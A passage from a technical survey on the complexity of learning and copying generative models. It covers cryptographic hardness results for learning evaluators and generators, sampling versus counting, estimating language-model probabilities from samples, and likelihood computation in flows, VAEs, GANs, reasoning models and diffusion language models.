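The test for evaluators also needs only random inputs, whereas the test for generators needs the function's value at inputs the generator picks. Pirnay and colleagues therefore use weak pseudorandom functions, which need to look random only to an algorithm given their values at random inputs. Every ordinary pseudorandom function is also a weak one. They prove that for distributions built from weak pseudorandom functions, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn an evaluator within total variation distance 1/9. Their attacker receives a random input and two candidate values, the function's true value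 and a random one. If the learner succeeds, the attacker can use the evaluator to pick the true value with probability at least 5/8.

With ordinary pseudorandom functions, as with signatures, choosing prompts or seeing next-token probabilities does not help a copier, because the attacker in the proof can already request f_k(x) for any x. Some small autoregressive student matches the model exactly, but no efficient copier can find even one that matches it roughly.

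### Which hard functions give hard distributions

The same construction turns any class of functions into a class of distributions. Pirnay and colleagues list what is known when the functions are pseudorandom, or merely hard to predict from random examples:

| Functions | Learning an evaluator | Learning a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom | Hard | Hard |
| Weak pseudorandom | Hard | Open |
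| Hard to predict, one output bit | Hard | Not necessarily hard |
| Hard to predict, up to order log n output bits | Hard | Open |
| Hard to predict, longer outputs | Open | Open |

When the output is short, an evaluator can predict the function by trying every possible output and choosing the most probable. With 20 output bits, this takes about a million evaluations. With 128 bits, it is infeasible, which is why the last row differs.

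The "not necessarily hard" entry comes from Xiao, who uses the residues from the hidden-coin section. Each function in his class has a secret number N, the product of two primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. For half of the inputs, the function outputs whether a number x is a residue modulo N, and for the other half it outputs one of the bits of N. Predicting the function would require recognising residues. A learner of generators only has to collect the bits of N, which takes about 34,000 samples on average if N has 2,048 bits. Its program can then generate each input together with its answer. If the program picks an x with Jacobi symbol −1, the answer is "no". Otherwise, it replaces x with either r² or −r² for a random r, and the answer is "yes" for r² and "no" for −r².

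No published work appears to settle the four open entries, but known constructions are enough to settle them all. Under standard assumptions, the answer in each case is "not necessarily hard".

For generators, adding zeros to the output of Xiao's functions is enough to cover functions with longer outputs. The functions remain just as hard to predict, and the generator can add the zeros too. For evaluators, the signature distributions of the last section give an example with longer outputs, in which the function maps a message to its unique signature followed by the public key. Predicting this function would mean forging signatures, but one sample is enough to learn an evaluator.

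Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, f_k(x) = xᵏ is a weak pseudorandom function in a suitable group, such as the squares modulo a large prime p for which (p − 1)/2 is also prime. The assumption says that no efficient algorithm given g, gᵃ and gᵇ can tell gᵃᵇ from a random member of the group. But a single sample (x, xᵏ) is enough to build a perfect generator, because raising both halves to the same power gives another correct pair. For example, with p = 23 and k = 3, one sample is (2, 8). Raising both numbers to the fourth power modulo 23 gives (16, 2), which is correct because 16³ also leaves a remainder of 2. Choosing the power at random from 1 to 11 makes the first number equally likely to be any of the 11 squares modulo 23.

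A copier can therefore sample this distribution exactly without finding k, but cannot feasibly learn even a crude evaluator. The example contradicts Sweke and colleagues' conjecture that generators are hard to learn for weak pseudorandom functions, if they mean the conjecture to cover all such functions. The example does not settle the case of noisy parity, where combining samples also combines their errors.

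### All polynomial-size circuits at once

Which kind of learning is harder can depend on the class being learned, so Xiao studies the most general class. He compares "learning to create", which means learning generators for all distributions that polynomial-size circuits can sample, with "learning to appreciate", which means PAC learning all yes-or-no functions that such circuits can compute. He shows that if PAC learning is hard on inputs that such circuits can sample, learning to create is also hard.

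We only need to consider circuits of size n², because adding zeros to the input makes a larger circuit quadratic in the input's length. For example, a circuit of size 100⁴ on 100 bits has quadratic size if zeros are added to make the input 10,000 bits long.

The proof assumes there is an efficient algorithm for learning to create, and uses it for PAC learning. By the argument of Theorem 17, this algorithm could break every pseudorandom function, so one-way functions would not exist. Then, given a circuit's output, an efficient algorithm could usually sample nearly uniformly from the inputs that produce it.

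To learn a function f, we give labelled examples (x, f(x)) to the algorithm that learns to create. It returns a circuit C that turns random bits into more labelled examples. The bits determine which x we get, so to label a particular x, we can invert the part of C that generates x to find bits that produce it, then run C on those bits and read the label.

If one-way functions exist, PAC learning is hard, but nobody has proved the converse. As far as anyone knows, then, the hardness of PAC learning is a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

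The theorem does not hold class by class. The residue functions above are one counterexample, and another uses a pseudorandom permutation, which is a pseudorandom function that never maps two inputs to the same output. Each function in this class returns one bit of the permutation's output and is hard to predict from x. But if samples contain several of these bits and not x, the bits are independent coin flips, except that the same bit may appear more than once, so a learner only has to find the positions that always agree.

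The theorem also applies only to accurate generators. No boosting method is known for generators, so rough ones might still be learnable even if PAC learning is hard, although Theorem 17 rules out learning many of these if one-way functions exist.

### Inputs that no small circuit can sample

Xiao's proof requires the inputs to come from a distribution that a small circuit can sample, because otherwise the circuit C may not exist. Standard PAC learning has no such requirement. Xiao gives evidence that the condition is hard to remove. Many proofs in complexity theory remain valid if every program can also consult a fixed extra function, called an oracle. He constructs an oracle that makes learning to create easy but leaves some functions hard to learn on inputs that are infeasible to sample. A proof that removes the condition would therefore need techniques that do not remain valid with every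 oracle.

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Samplability Makes Learning Easier*, point out that one-way functions do not exist relative to Xiao's oracle, since by Theorem 17 their existence would make learning to create hard. They therefore do not treat the oracle as evidence about the real world. Their own result assumes that both one-way functions and explicit evasive sets exist. A set is evasive if no small circuit can sample it much better than by memorising a short list of its members, and explicit if a small circuit can check membership. The set of valid signed messages is explicit but not evasive, because a small circuit that contains the secret key can sample it.

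In their class, each function is pseudorandom inside an evasive set and 0 everywhere else. Inputs generated by a small circuit mostly fall outside the set or on a short list of its members, so a learner can succeed by storing the labels it has seen and answering 0 for everything else. If the inputs are drawn uniformly from the set, learning the function would mean breaking the pseudorandom function.

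The existence of explicit evasive sets is a new assumption, though Blanc and colleagues show that it holds relative to a random oracle. Their result concerns a special class. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, PAC learning is already hard on uniformly random inputs, which are easy to sample, if one-way functions exist.

### Quantum learners

Some pseudorandom functions are secure against classical computers but not quantum ones. Sweke and colleagues build one from the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, using the left-or-right construction described above. At each step, the construction computes gᵇ from the current number b if the next bit of x is 0, or (gᵃ)ᵇ if it is 1, and a simple conversion turns the result into the next number. Each sample contains x, the function's value, and the public numbers p, g and gᵃ. If the assumption holds, no efficient classical algorithm can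 learn a generator for these distributions.

A quantum computer can efficiently recover b from gᵇ. The sample shows which operation each step used, so a quantum learner can undo the steps one at a time until it reaches the key. A single sample is enough, and the resulting generator is exact and runs on an ordinary computer.

Pirnay and colleagues extended the result to evaluators, using the same class of distributions. Classical learners fail because the function is pseudorandom, while a quantum learner that finds the key can write an exact evaluator. Pirnay and colleagues describe the distributions as artificial, and the algorithm needs a large, error-corrected quantum computer. Pirnay, Jerbi and colleagues (2024) need no cryptographic assumption in *An unconditional distribution learning advantage with shallow quantum circuits*, but they compare only quantum and classical generators that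 are constant-depth circuits.

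## Turning samples into probabilities and probabilities into samples

In the separations so far, a learner sees samples from an unknown distribution. But when the distribution comes from a known problem, sampling and computing probabilities are often equally hard. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, proved that for "self-reducible" problems, an efficient program for either task can be turned into an efficient program for the other. Both conversions work one symbol at a time, as language models do. A copier can therefore estimate a model's probabilities from its text alone, provided the interface continues any text the copier supplies.

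### Self-reducible problems

The formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)" from the OR-gate section has five satisfying assignments. Setting x₁ to 1 leaves the formula "x₂ or x₃", and setting it to 0 leaves a formula that requires x₂ to be 1. Both are smaller problems of the same kind. A problem is self-reducible if fixing the first symbol of a solution always leaves such a smaller problem. In the formal definition, which Rubinfeld and Agrawal (2006) reproduce in *Lecture 9*, an efficient program takes a problem and the beginning of a solution, and returns a problem whose solutions are exactly the possible endings. The new problem must be no larger than the original.

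If a problem has F equally likely solutions, each has probability 1/F, so an evaluator needs to know F. An approximate counter estimates F to within a factor of 1 + ε, with probability at least 3/4, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε. An almost uniform sampler draws solutions from a distribution within total variation distance δ of uniform. The theorem is that a self-reducible problem whose solutions are easy to check has an efficient approximate counter if and only if it has an efficient almost uniform sampler.

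DNF formulas have both an efficient approximate counter and an efficient near-uniform sampler, even though counting their satisfying assignments exactly is #P-complete. For general formulas, Rubinfeld and Dour (2026) explain in *Lecture 11* that an efficient approximate counter would solve an NP-complete problem, because it could tell a formula with no satisfying assignments from one with at least one. Near-uniform sampling is then hard too, because the theorem turns a near-uniform sampler into an approximate counter.

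### Sampling with a counter

The sampling algorithm counts the solutions that begin with 0 and those that begin with 1. It picks the first symbol with probability proportional to its count, fixes it, and repeats on the smaller problem.

In the example, three solutions have x₁ = 1 and two have x₁ = 0, so the algorithm picks 1 with probability 3/5. Of those three solutions, two have x₂ = 1 and one has x₂ = 0, so it then picks 0 with probability 1/3. That forces x₃ to be 1. The probability of producing 101 is therefore

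3/5 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/5.

The other four solutions also have probability 1/5, because the intermediate counts always cancel.

With an approximate counter, the errors in the ratios multiply. Rubinfeld and Dour show that for n symbols, a relative error of ε/2n in each count keeps the error in each solution's probability to about ε. For 100 symbols and an error of 10%, each count must be accurate to within 0.05%. The algorithm can then even out most of the remaining differences in probability. It can compute how likely it was to produce a given solution, so it can more often discard the solutions it produces too often, starting again after each discard.

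### Counting with a sampler

Trying random assignments is usually a hopeless way to count solutions. If a formula with 100 variables has 2⁵⁰ solutions, only one random assignment in 2⁵⁰ satisfies it. The counting algorithm instead breaks this tiny probability into larger ones:

1. Draw many random solutions, and find the more common value of x₁ and its frequency.
2. Fix x₁ at that value, which leaves a smaller formula.
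3. Draw new random solutions of the smaller formula, and continue in the same way until every variable has a value.
4. Multiply the frequencies together and take the reciprocal.

In the example, about 3/5 of the samples have x₁ = 1. Among those, about 2/3 have x₂ = 1. Both values of x₃ are then possible, so each appears about 1/2 of the time. The product is 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5, and its reciprocal gives the number of solutions, five.

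The product estimates the probability of one particular solution. Every solution has probability 1/F, so the algorithm can always follow the more common value, which has a frequency of at least 1/2. As Rubinfeld and Agrawal explain, measuring the frequency of a rare value accurately would take many more samples.

The textbook chapter *Sampling and counting* calculates how many samples are needed to estimate the number of matchings in a network, where a matching is a set of links with no two sharing an endpoint. The algorithm removes the network's m links one at a time and estimates the fraction of matchings that remain after each removal, which is always at least 1/2. About 75m/ε² samples per fraction, or 75m²/ε² in total, are enough to estimate the number of matchings to within a factor of e^ε at least three quarters of the time. With 100 links and ε = 0.1, that is 75 million samples. One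 more decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many. Reducing a sampler's error δ takes much less additional computation, because its running time needs to grow only with log(1/δ).

The theorem assumes that the problem is known. If a learner sees only random solutions, learning to sample can be hard even when sampling from the known formula is easy, as with the message authentication codes in an earlier section. De and colleagues also prove the reverse, assuming that graph isomorphism (the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes) is hard. Under this assumption, there is a problem for which an efficient algorithm can learn to sample from examples, but no efficient algorithm can sample from the full description.

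### Estimating a language model's probabilities from its text

The same algorithms work for language models if, instead of counting the solutions that begin with a given prefix, we add up the probabilities of all texts that begin with it. Dividing the total for the prefix plus one more token by the total for the prefix alone gives the probability of that token coming next. Someone copying the model can use these next-token probabilities both to generate text and to compute its probability.

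A text-only interface does not return these ratios, but it may let the copier estimate them. If the interface accepts any prefix, the copier can work on the smaller problem of completing the text from that prefix. To estimate the probability of a given text, the copier submits the text's first t − 1 tokens, samples the next token many times, and records how often it matches the t-th token. The copier repeats this for every position and multiplies the frequencies to get the estimate.

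Suppose the copier takes s samples at each position, and the correct token at position t has probability p_t. The variance of each frequency, relative to the square of its true value, is (1 − p_t)/(p_t · s). When the total error is small, these relative variances approximately add:

relative variance of the product ≈ (1/s) × Σ (1 − p_t)/p_t.

For 100 tokens that each have probability 0.1, every term in the sum is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the relative variance is about 900/s. A relative standard error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, so the copier needs s = 90,000 samples per position, or 9 million in total.

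The whole text has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the model would need about 10¹⁰⁰ attempts to produce it without a prefix. If the text were 200 tokens long, the number of attempts would rise to about 10²⁰⁰, but the position-by-position method would need only four times as many samples as before.

Nine million requests still take a lot of computation. The prefixes average about 50 tokens, so the model has to process about 450 million tokens if each request is handled separately. A rougher estimate needs fewer samples. The text's log-probability is about 332 bits, and estimating it with a standard error of one bit takes about 190,000 samples. An interface that offers scoring gives the log-probability in a single pass through the 100 tokens, with no sampling error.

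### When the estimates fail

The counting algorithm can avoid rare values, but a copier who wants the probability of a particular text has to measure every token in it. A token with probability one in a million needs about 100 million samples for a standard error of 10%. If one of the 100 tokens is this rare and the others still have probability 0.1, the same standard error for the whole text takes about 168 million samples, even if the copier divides them among the positions as efficiently as possible. If a token never appears in the samples, the estimate for the whole text is zero, but absence from 90,000 samples shows only that the token's probability is probably below about 1 in 30,000. The lecture notes *DNF counting* describe small probabilities as the limiting factor in this kind of estimation, and add that changing the sample space sometimes helps. A copier with a text-only interface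 usually can't do that.

Many systems also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. Temperatures below 1 make probable tokens more probable. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities from about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A copier who knows the temperature can reverse this example's change by taking the square root of each token's frequency in the samples and rescaling them to sum to 1. But the rescaling depends on every token in the vocabulary, including tokens too rare to have appeared.

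A copier can't work out an unknown temperature from the samples alone, because a model with logits of 4, 2 and 0 at a temperature of 1 would produce the same frequencies. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of zero, shows only which token is most probable.

Top-k and nucleus sampling remove some tokens, so the copier's estimate for any text that contains a removed token is zero. The estimates for the remaining tokens are too high. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and k = 2, the system rescales the combined probability of the two remaining tokens from 0.91 to 1. If this happened at each of 100 positions, the estimate for the whole text would be too high by a factor of about 12,500.

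The sample frequencies accurately estimate the distribution the system samples from, even if changes to the temperature or truncation have altered it. Those changes matter only if the copier wants the underlying model's probabilities.

The method fails if the copier can't supply prefixes. Some chat interfaces, for example, accept a question but not the beginning of an answer. The copier can then use only answers that happen to begin with the right tokens. If each token has probability 0.1, about 900,000 of 9 million answers begin with the right token, 90,000 begin with the right two, and on average fewer than one begins with the right seven. The copier therefore learns almost nothing about the other 93 tokens. It could put the beginning of the answer in the question and ask the model to continue it, but the model may then give different probabilities.

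### Why whole-string probabilities do not give a sampler

Suppose a distribution gives probability 1 to a single secret string of 100 bits. An evaluator for whole strings returns 1 for that string and 0 for every other, so anyone who can only query it needs about 2⁹⁹ guesses on average to find the string.

Finding the string takes only 100 queries with an evaluator for prefixes, which returns the total probability of all strings that begin with the given bits. The first query returns the probability of strings that begin with 0. If that probability is 1, the first bit is 0. Otherwise, the first bit is 1. Each further query reveals the next bit in the same way.

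The sampling algorithm of Jerrum and colleagues needs these prefix totals. An evaluator for whole strings does not provide them directly, because the probability that a 100-bit string begins with 1 is a sum over 2⁹⁹ strings. With the signature distributions, for example, anyone with the public key can compute the probability of a complete signed message but not of an unfinished signature.

Suppose a language-model interface returns the probability of any unfinished text, meaning the total probability of all complete texts that begin with it. A copier can then find the probability of a given next token by dividing the probability of the text with that token added by the probability of the text without it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, finding the full distribution of one token would take about 100,000 queries. This method does not work if the interface scores only complete texts.

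Evaluators can still sometimes help with sampling. *Sampling and counting* describes a random walk through the matchings of a network. At each step, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it picks a random link and removes it if it is already in the matching, or adds it if the result is still a matching. After a polynomial number of steps, every matching is almost equally likely.

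Similar walks can handle unequal probabilities by comparing the probability of the current outcome with that of a proposed one, but they are not always fast. With the secret string, nearly every comparison would be between two outcomes of probability zero, which would not help the walk find the string.

### Distributions with hard next-token probabilities

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves that next-token probabilities can be hard to compute even when whole texts are easy to score. In the paper's example, a text is valid if it consists of a logical formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A valid text with ℓ symbols scores (1/3)^(ℓ+1), and any other text scores 0, so a program can find the score by checking the assignment. Dividing each score by the total over all texts turns it into a probability.

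An autoregressive model has to produce the formula first and then a solution to it. To show that this is hard, Lin and colleagues convert any formula φ to a new formula φ′ with an extra variable at the front. φ′ is true when all its variables are 0, or when the first variable is 1 and the others satisfy φ. If φ has k solutions, φ′ has k + 1, and they are all equally likely to follow φ′ in the text. The next-token probability is therefore

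P(next bit is 1, given φ′) = k/(k + 1).

This is 0 if φ has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has one, so even a rough estimate is enough to determine whether φ is satisfiable. An efficient autoregressive model of the distribution could therefore be used to solve an NP-complete problem. If polynomial-size circuits can't do this, as Lin and colleagues assume, then no autoregressive model of polynomial size and running time can represent the distribution, however much data and computing power went into training it.

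Even approximating the next-token probabilities is infeasible. Lin and colleagues prove that they cannot feasibly be estimated to within any constant factor after every prefix, including in a version where every string has a positive probability. They also show that any model of polynomial size and running time that gives every valid text a positive probability, as a softmax does, must rank some invalid text at least as high as some valid one.

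These results concern the hardest formulas. A student could have a small KL divergence and still be wrong about formulas that rarely occur. For typical texts to be hard as well, we need a problem that is hard on average, such as factoring.

A program can pick two different random 1,024-bit primes and output their product followed by the primes, smaller first, as in "77 = 7 × 11". This program is an efficient generator. An efficient evaluator also exists, because the primes and their product are easy to check and every valid line has the same probability, which can be computed very accurately from known estimates of the number of primes. However, an autoregressive student must produce the product before the factors. If its distribution were within total variation distance 0.1 of the target, anyone could give it a random product as a prefix, and it would continue with the correct factors at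 least 80% of the time. If factoring such numbers is hard, no efficient autoregressive student can be this accurate, so a distribution can have both an efficient generator and an efficient evaluator but no efficient autoregressive model. Putting the primes first, as in "7 × 11 = 77", removes the difficulty.

Lin and colleagues discuss energy-based models as one alternative. Such a model computes a score for each whole text but has no efficient way to sample. In their experiments, they multiplied a trained autoregressive model's probabilities by a learned correction of this kind, which improved predictions of ordinary text slightly but significantly in every setting they tried.

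### The limit on autoregressive students

As the first section noted, an efficient autoregressive student is also an evaluator. It therefore can't closely copy every distribution in a class that is efficiently learnable only with a generator. This is an inference from the definitions and the 1994 hardness theorems, and Kearns and colleagues don't state it for language models.

Such a student would fail on the hidden-coin distributions, whose samples are in effect encrypted flips of a biased coin. Suppose N = 77, r = 3/4, and the student writes each number as seven bits. Then 16 is 0010000 and 17 is 0010001, which differ only in the last bit. Since 16 is a residue, it has probability 1/20, while 17 is a non-residue with probability 1/60. After the prefix 001000, the student should therefore give 0 a probability of 3/4. This requires distinguishing the residue from the non-residue, which is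 infeasible for large N without its factors. As the hidden-coin section showed, an evaluator that ignores the coin can still come within one bit of the target, so this limit rules out only close copies.

The sampler of Kearns and colleagues avoids the difficulty because it determines all the bits at once, by multiplying a stored number by a random square, rather than one at a time. Counting frequencies does not turn this sampler into an evaluator, because it can't continue a supplied prefix. Only about one in 9 million outputs would begin with a given string of 23 bits, and a number modulo a 2,048-bit N has about 2,000 more bits.

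An autoregressive model can avoid this limit if it produces hidden text first. It could choose one of the stored numbers, write down a random x, work through the multiplication, and show the user only the result. Each token would be easy to compute, so the model could reproduce the 1994 sampler. A copier could build such a model directly, although ordinary training on the visible numbers might not produce it. The model would no longer be an efficient evaluator for the visible numbers, because the probability of each one is a sum over all the hidden texts that could have led to it.

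Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Autoregressive models with a polynomial amount of hidden text can still sample efficiently, but computing the probability of the visible text may be infeasible. In exchange, the models can represent many more distributions. For any set of texts whose members have short, easily checked proofs of membership, some model of this kind produces exactly the texts in the set.

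Language models that write private reasoning before an answer have the same structure. The probabilities of the answer's tokens depend on the reasoning the model has just written, so the overall probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning the model could have written first.

*Beyond Autoregression* (2024) notes that intermediate steps can extend what autoregressive Transformers can express. In the factoring example, hidden text before the product would let a model choose two primes, then write their product followed by the factors. But if the user supplies the product, the hidden text comes too late to choose the primes, and the model still has to factor the number.

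## Which generative models can report their own probabilities

Explicit generative models can compute the probability of an outcome, as an autoregressive student can for any token sequence. Many other kinds of generative model are implicit and can only sample. In *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016), Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan credit the distinction to Diggle and Gratton, who in 1984 separated "prescribed" statistical models, which come with a formula for the distribution, from implicit ones, which come with a procedure for producing data. Simulators of the weather or of a population's genes are typically implicit. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) points out that a model can be both if it has a formula and a simple sampling procedure.

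A formula is useful only if a computer can evaluate it in reasonable time, and the main families of generative model differ widely in this respect.

### What a probability query costs

An autoregressive model computes the probability of a text by multiplying its next-token probabilities. A Transformer computes all of these probabilities in a single pass, so evaluating a text is usually faster than generating it.

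Models of images and sound usually work with continuous numbers. Any exact value then has probability zero, so these models use densities, which measure probability per unit of volume. A normalizing flow draws random noise z from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and transforms it with an invertible function f. To find the density of an output x, we run the function backwards and correct for how much it stretches space:

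p(x) = p_noise(f⁻¹(x)) × |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f⁻¹. If f doubles its input, for example, the output 2 comes from the noise value 1. A standard bell curve has density 0.242 there, and doubling spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density at 2 is 0.121. The answer is exact, but every layer of the network must be invertible and have a determinant that is easy to compute. Tewari notes that these requirements can limit what a flow can represent.

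A variational autoencoder (VAE) also starts with random noise z, but its network (the decoder) only determines a distribution over outputs, p(x|z). The probability of x is an average over all possible z, which is too expensive to compute. A second network, the encoder, looks at x and proposes a distribution q(z|x) over the noise that might have produced it. This gives a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ (average of log p(x|z) over z from q) − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

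Researchers call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It falls short of the true value by the KL divergence from q to the true distribution of z given x.

Suppose a model flips a hidden fair coin, then outputs a certain word with probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails. The word's probability is 0.5. If the encoder gives heads and tails equal probability regardless of the word, the bound averages the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.3. If it gives heads a probability of 0.9, which is correct given the word, the bound corresponds to exactly 0.5. Someone who sees only the bound can't tell how far it is from the true probability.

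A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, a fixed process q turns an example x₀ into noisier and noisier versions x₁, …, x_T, and a network learns to reverse each step. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and applies the reverse steps. The probability of x₀ is again a sum over everything that could have come before it, and the usual bound is

log p(x₀) ≥ average over q of log [p(x₀, …, x_T) / q(x₁, …, x_T | x₀)].

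Image diffusion models also have a deterministic version, in which a differential equation turns the initial noise into an image. This version is a continuous-time flow, so an image's log-density equals the log-density of its starting noise plus a correction for how much the flow stretches space along the path. Computing this means solving the equation in small steps and usually estimating the stretching by sampling random directions, so the result is a numerical estimate. It applies to the deterministic sampler, whose distribution matches the random sampler's only if the network has learned its task perfectly.

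A generative adversarial network (GAN) offers no usable formula. Its generator is a function G that turns noise z into an output G(z), and nothing requires G to be invertible. During training, a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell real data from generated data while the generator learns to fool it. As Tewari explains, the ideal discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_model(x)).

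If the generator were perfect, D would be 1/2 everywhere, which shows that the two densities are equal but gives the value of neither.

### Estimating the probabilities of an implicit model

A GAN that turns 100 random numbers into an image with 200,000 pixel values can produce only images on a thin surface in the space of all images. Nearly every real photograph lies off this surface and has density zero. Getting a useful density therefore requires changing the model slightly, for example by adding a little random noise to every pixel. The density of an image x is then the average of p(x|z) over all random inputs z, as for a VAE.

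Simply drawing random values of z and averaging rarely works, because almost none of them produce an image close to x. Annealed importance sampling approaches the right values gradually, in K stages:

1. Draw z at random and set a weight w to 1.
2. Multiply w by p(x|z) raised to the power 1/K.
3. Move z a few steps in a random walk that favours values more likely to produce x. At stage j, the walk should visit each z in proportion to p(z) · p(x|z)^(j/K).
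4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until w has K factors.

The average of w over many runs is an unbiased estimate of p(x). The method works because, like the counting algorithm in the last section, it splits a tiny probability into a product of larger factors.

The estimate fails when the random walks get stuck. If two separate regions of z can produce x and the walks find only one, the estimate is usually too low, and the error can't be seen in the output. The result also depends heavily on the added noise. For an image that the generator can produce exactly, halving the width of the noise multiplies the density by nearly two for each of the 200,000 pixel values. The method requires computing p(x|z) for chosen values of z, so a copier can use it on a student but not on a teacher that only returns samples.

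Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan show that a classifier trained to distinguish samples from two distributions also estimates the ratio of their densities, so samples are enough to learn the ratio. Suppose we mix equal numbers of samples from an implicit model and from a reference distribution whose probabilities we can compute. If the ideal classifier gives an outcome an 80% chance of coming from the model, the outcome is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely under the model as under the reference. Multiplying the outcome's reference probability by 4 gives its probability under the model.

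This works best when the distributions are similar. Otherwise the classifier's outputs are close to 0 or 1, where small errors change the estimated ratio a lot. An output of 0.999 means a ratio of about 1,000, and 0.9999 means about 10,000. The classifier can also miss real differences. With hidden coins at r = 0.9 and random numbers with symbol +1 as the reference, the true ratio is 1.8 for residues and 0.2 for non-residues. But no efficient classifier can do noticeably better than guessing, so the estimated ratio is about 1 for nearly every outcome.

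Better techniques cannot remove all of these failures if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds. An efficient method that accurately estimated every generator's probabilities would turn the hidden-coin sampler of Kearns and colleagues into an efficient evaluator, which the assumption rules out.

### Answers that follow reasoning

A deployed language model can be explicit at one level and implicit at another. As the last section noted, the probability of an answer that follows private reasoning is an average over all the reasoning the model could have written first. For a question x, reasoning z and answer y, it is

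p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x, z).

Sampling an answer takes one run, and the model can compute both factors for any z. However, *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) and *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describe the sum as intractable.

When answers are short, repeated runs give a good estimate of an answer's probability. If a model answers "12" in 300 of 1,000 runs, the estimate is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.014. Researchers often use far fewer runs. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) normally uses 16 to estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer at each point in its reasoning, and describes that number as enough for comparing trends. With 16 runs, an answer with a probability of 0.05 has a 44% chance of never appearing.

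Counting how often an answer appears in samples doesn't work for long answers, which almost never recur. Someone who can compute the probability of a given text can instead sample many reasoning texts and average p(y|x, z), the probability of the answer given the prompt and each reasoning text. This gives a positive estimate even if the answer never appears in a sample. But the estimate can be far too low if the answer is likely only after particular reasoning. Suppose the model chooses one of a million equally likely plans, and an essay has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ after one of them but 10⁻¹⁵⁰ after any other. The essay's true probability is about 10⁻¹⁰⁶. With 1,000 samples, there is a 99.9% chance that none contains that one plan, in which case the estimate is 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

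The token-by-token method of the last section does not help if the model reasons afresh for each token. Suppose the reasoning is a hidden coin flip, and each word of a two-word answer has probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails. The answer's probability is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Measuring each word with a new flip gives 0.5 both times, and the product is 0.25. The first word is evidence that the coin landed heads, and flipping again discards that evidence.

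A better method is to infer the reasoning from the answer, as a VAE's encoder infers z from x. In the essay example, a program that could recognise the plan from the essay would need only one sample. It would multiply the plan's probability, 10⁻⁶, by the essay's probability given that plan, 10⁻¹⁰⁰. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* trains a model to propose reasoning from a question and a hint about its answer, and *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* trains one to reconstruct the reasoning from the answer. Both papers use these models to improve the original model's reasoning. To estimate an answer's probability with them, we would also need to score the reasoning under the original model.

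Systems that call tools have the same problem, with more hidden steps. If a system searches the web before answering, the probability of its answer is a sum over every search it might make and every set of results it might receive. A model that only reasons can compute the exact probability of one complete transcript, but a model that searches can compute only the probability of the tokens it writes, because the results come from an outside program and may change from day to day. A calculator always returns the same result for the same input, so a complete transcript still has an exact probability, though finding the answer's probability still requires summing over transcripts.

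### Diffusion language models

Most language models are autoregressive, but several large diffusion models for text appeared in 2025 and 2026. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes two main types. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks. At each step, the network predicts every missing token, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions. A uniform-state model starts with random tokens and keeps replacing them until they form coherent text. Both types usually generate text in blocks from left to right, using diffusion within each block.

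Diffusion language models are appealing because they are fast. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a uniform-state model with blocks of 256 tokens. It produces about 20 tokens per pass through the network and roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 processor. The disadvantage is that the model chooses the tokens in each step independently of one another. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", where each word would fit a different sentence.

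A masked diffusion model could have filled in the same text in many orders, and its probability is a sum over all of them. Even if the sampler fills in one token at a time, a block of 4 tokens has 24 orders and a block of 16 has about 21 trillion. The usual bound avoids the sum by masking each token of x with probability t and checking how well the network restores the missing ones:

log p(x) ≥ average over t and masks of (1/t) · log p(masked tokens | visible tokens),

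with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, explain that this equals the average log-probability over random orders. As in the coin example, averaging logarithms gives a lower value than the logarithm of the average.

Papers usually report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average log-loss per token in bits. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. A lower bound on the log-probability gives an upper bound on perplexity. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that these upper bounds are easy to misread next to the exact values of autoregressive models, especially because papers also use different units.

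*TUBE* (Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues, 2026) measured how loose the bound is. For a small model with blocks of 4 tokens, the researchers summed the probabilities over all 24 orders of filling in a block to get the exact perplexity on a collection of web text. Turok and colleagues evaluated what appears to be the same model with a different sampler, which always fills in the token the network is most confident about.

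| Model and method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive model, exact | 17.54 |
| Diffusion in random order, exact | 18.46 |
| Diffusion in random order, usual bound | at most 21.36 |
| Diffusion with the most confident token first, exact | 19.73 |

The bound makes the diffusion model's disadvantage look about four times as large as it is. Perplexities of 18.46 and 21.36 differ by about 0.21 bits per token, so the bound on the probability of a 100-token text would typically be too low by a factor of about 2 million. The bound is estimated from random orders, and Turok and colleagues report a perplexity of 20.73 for it.

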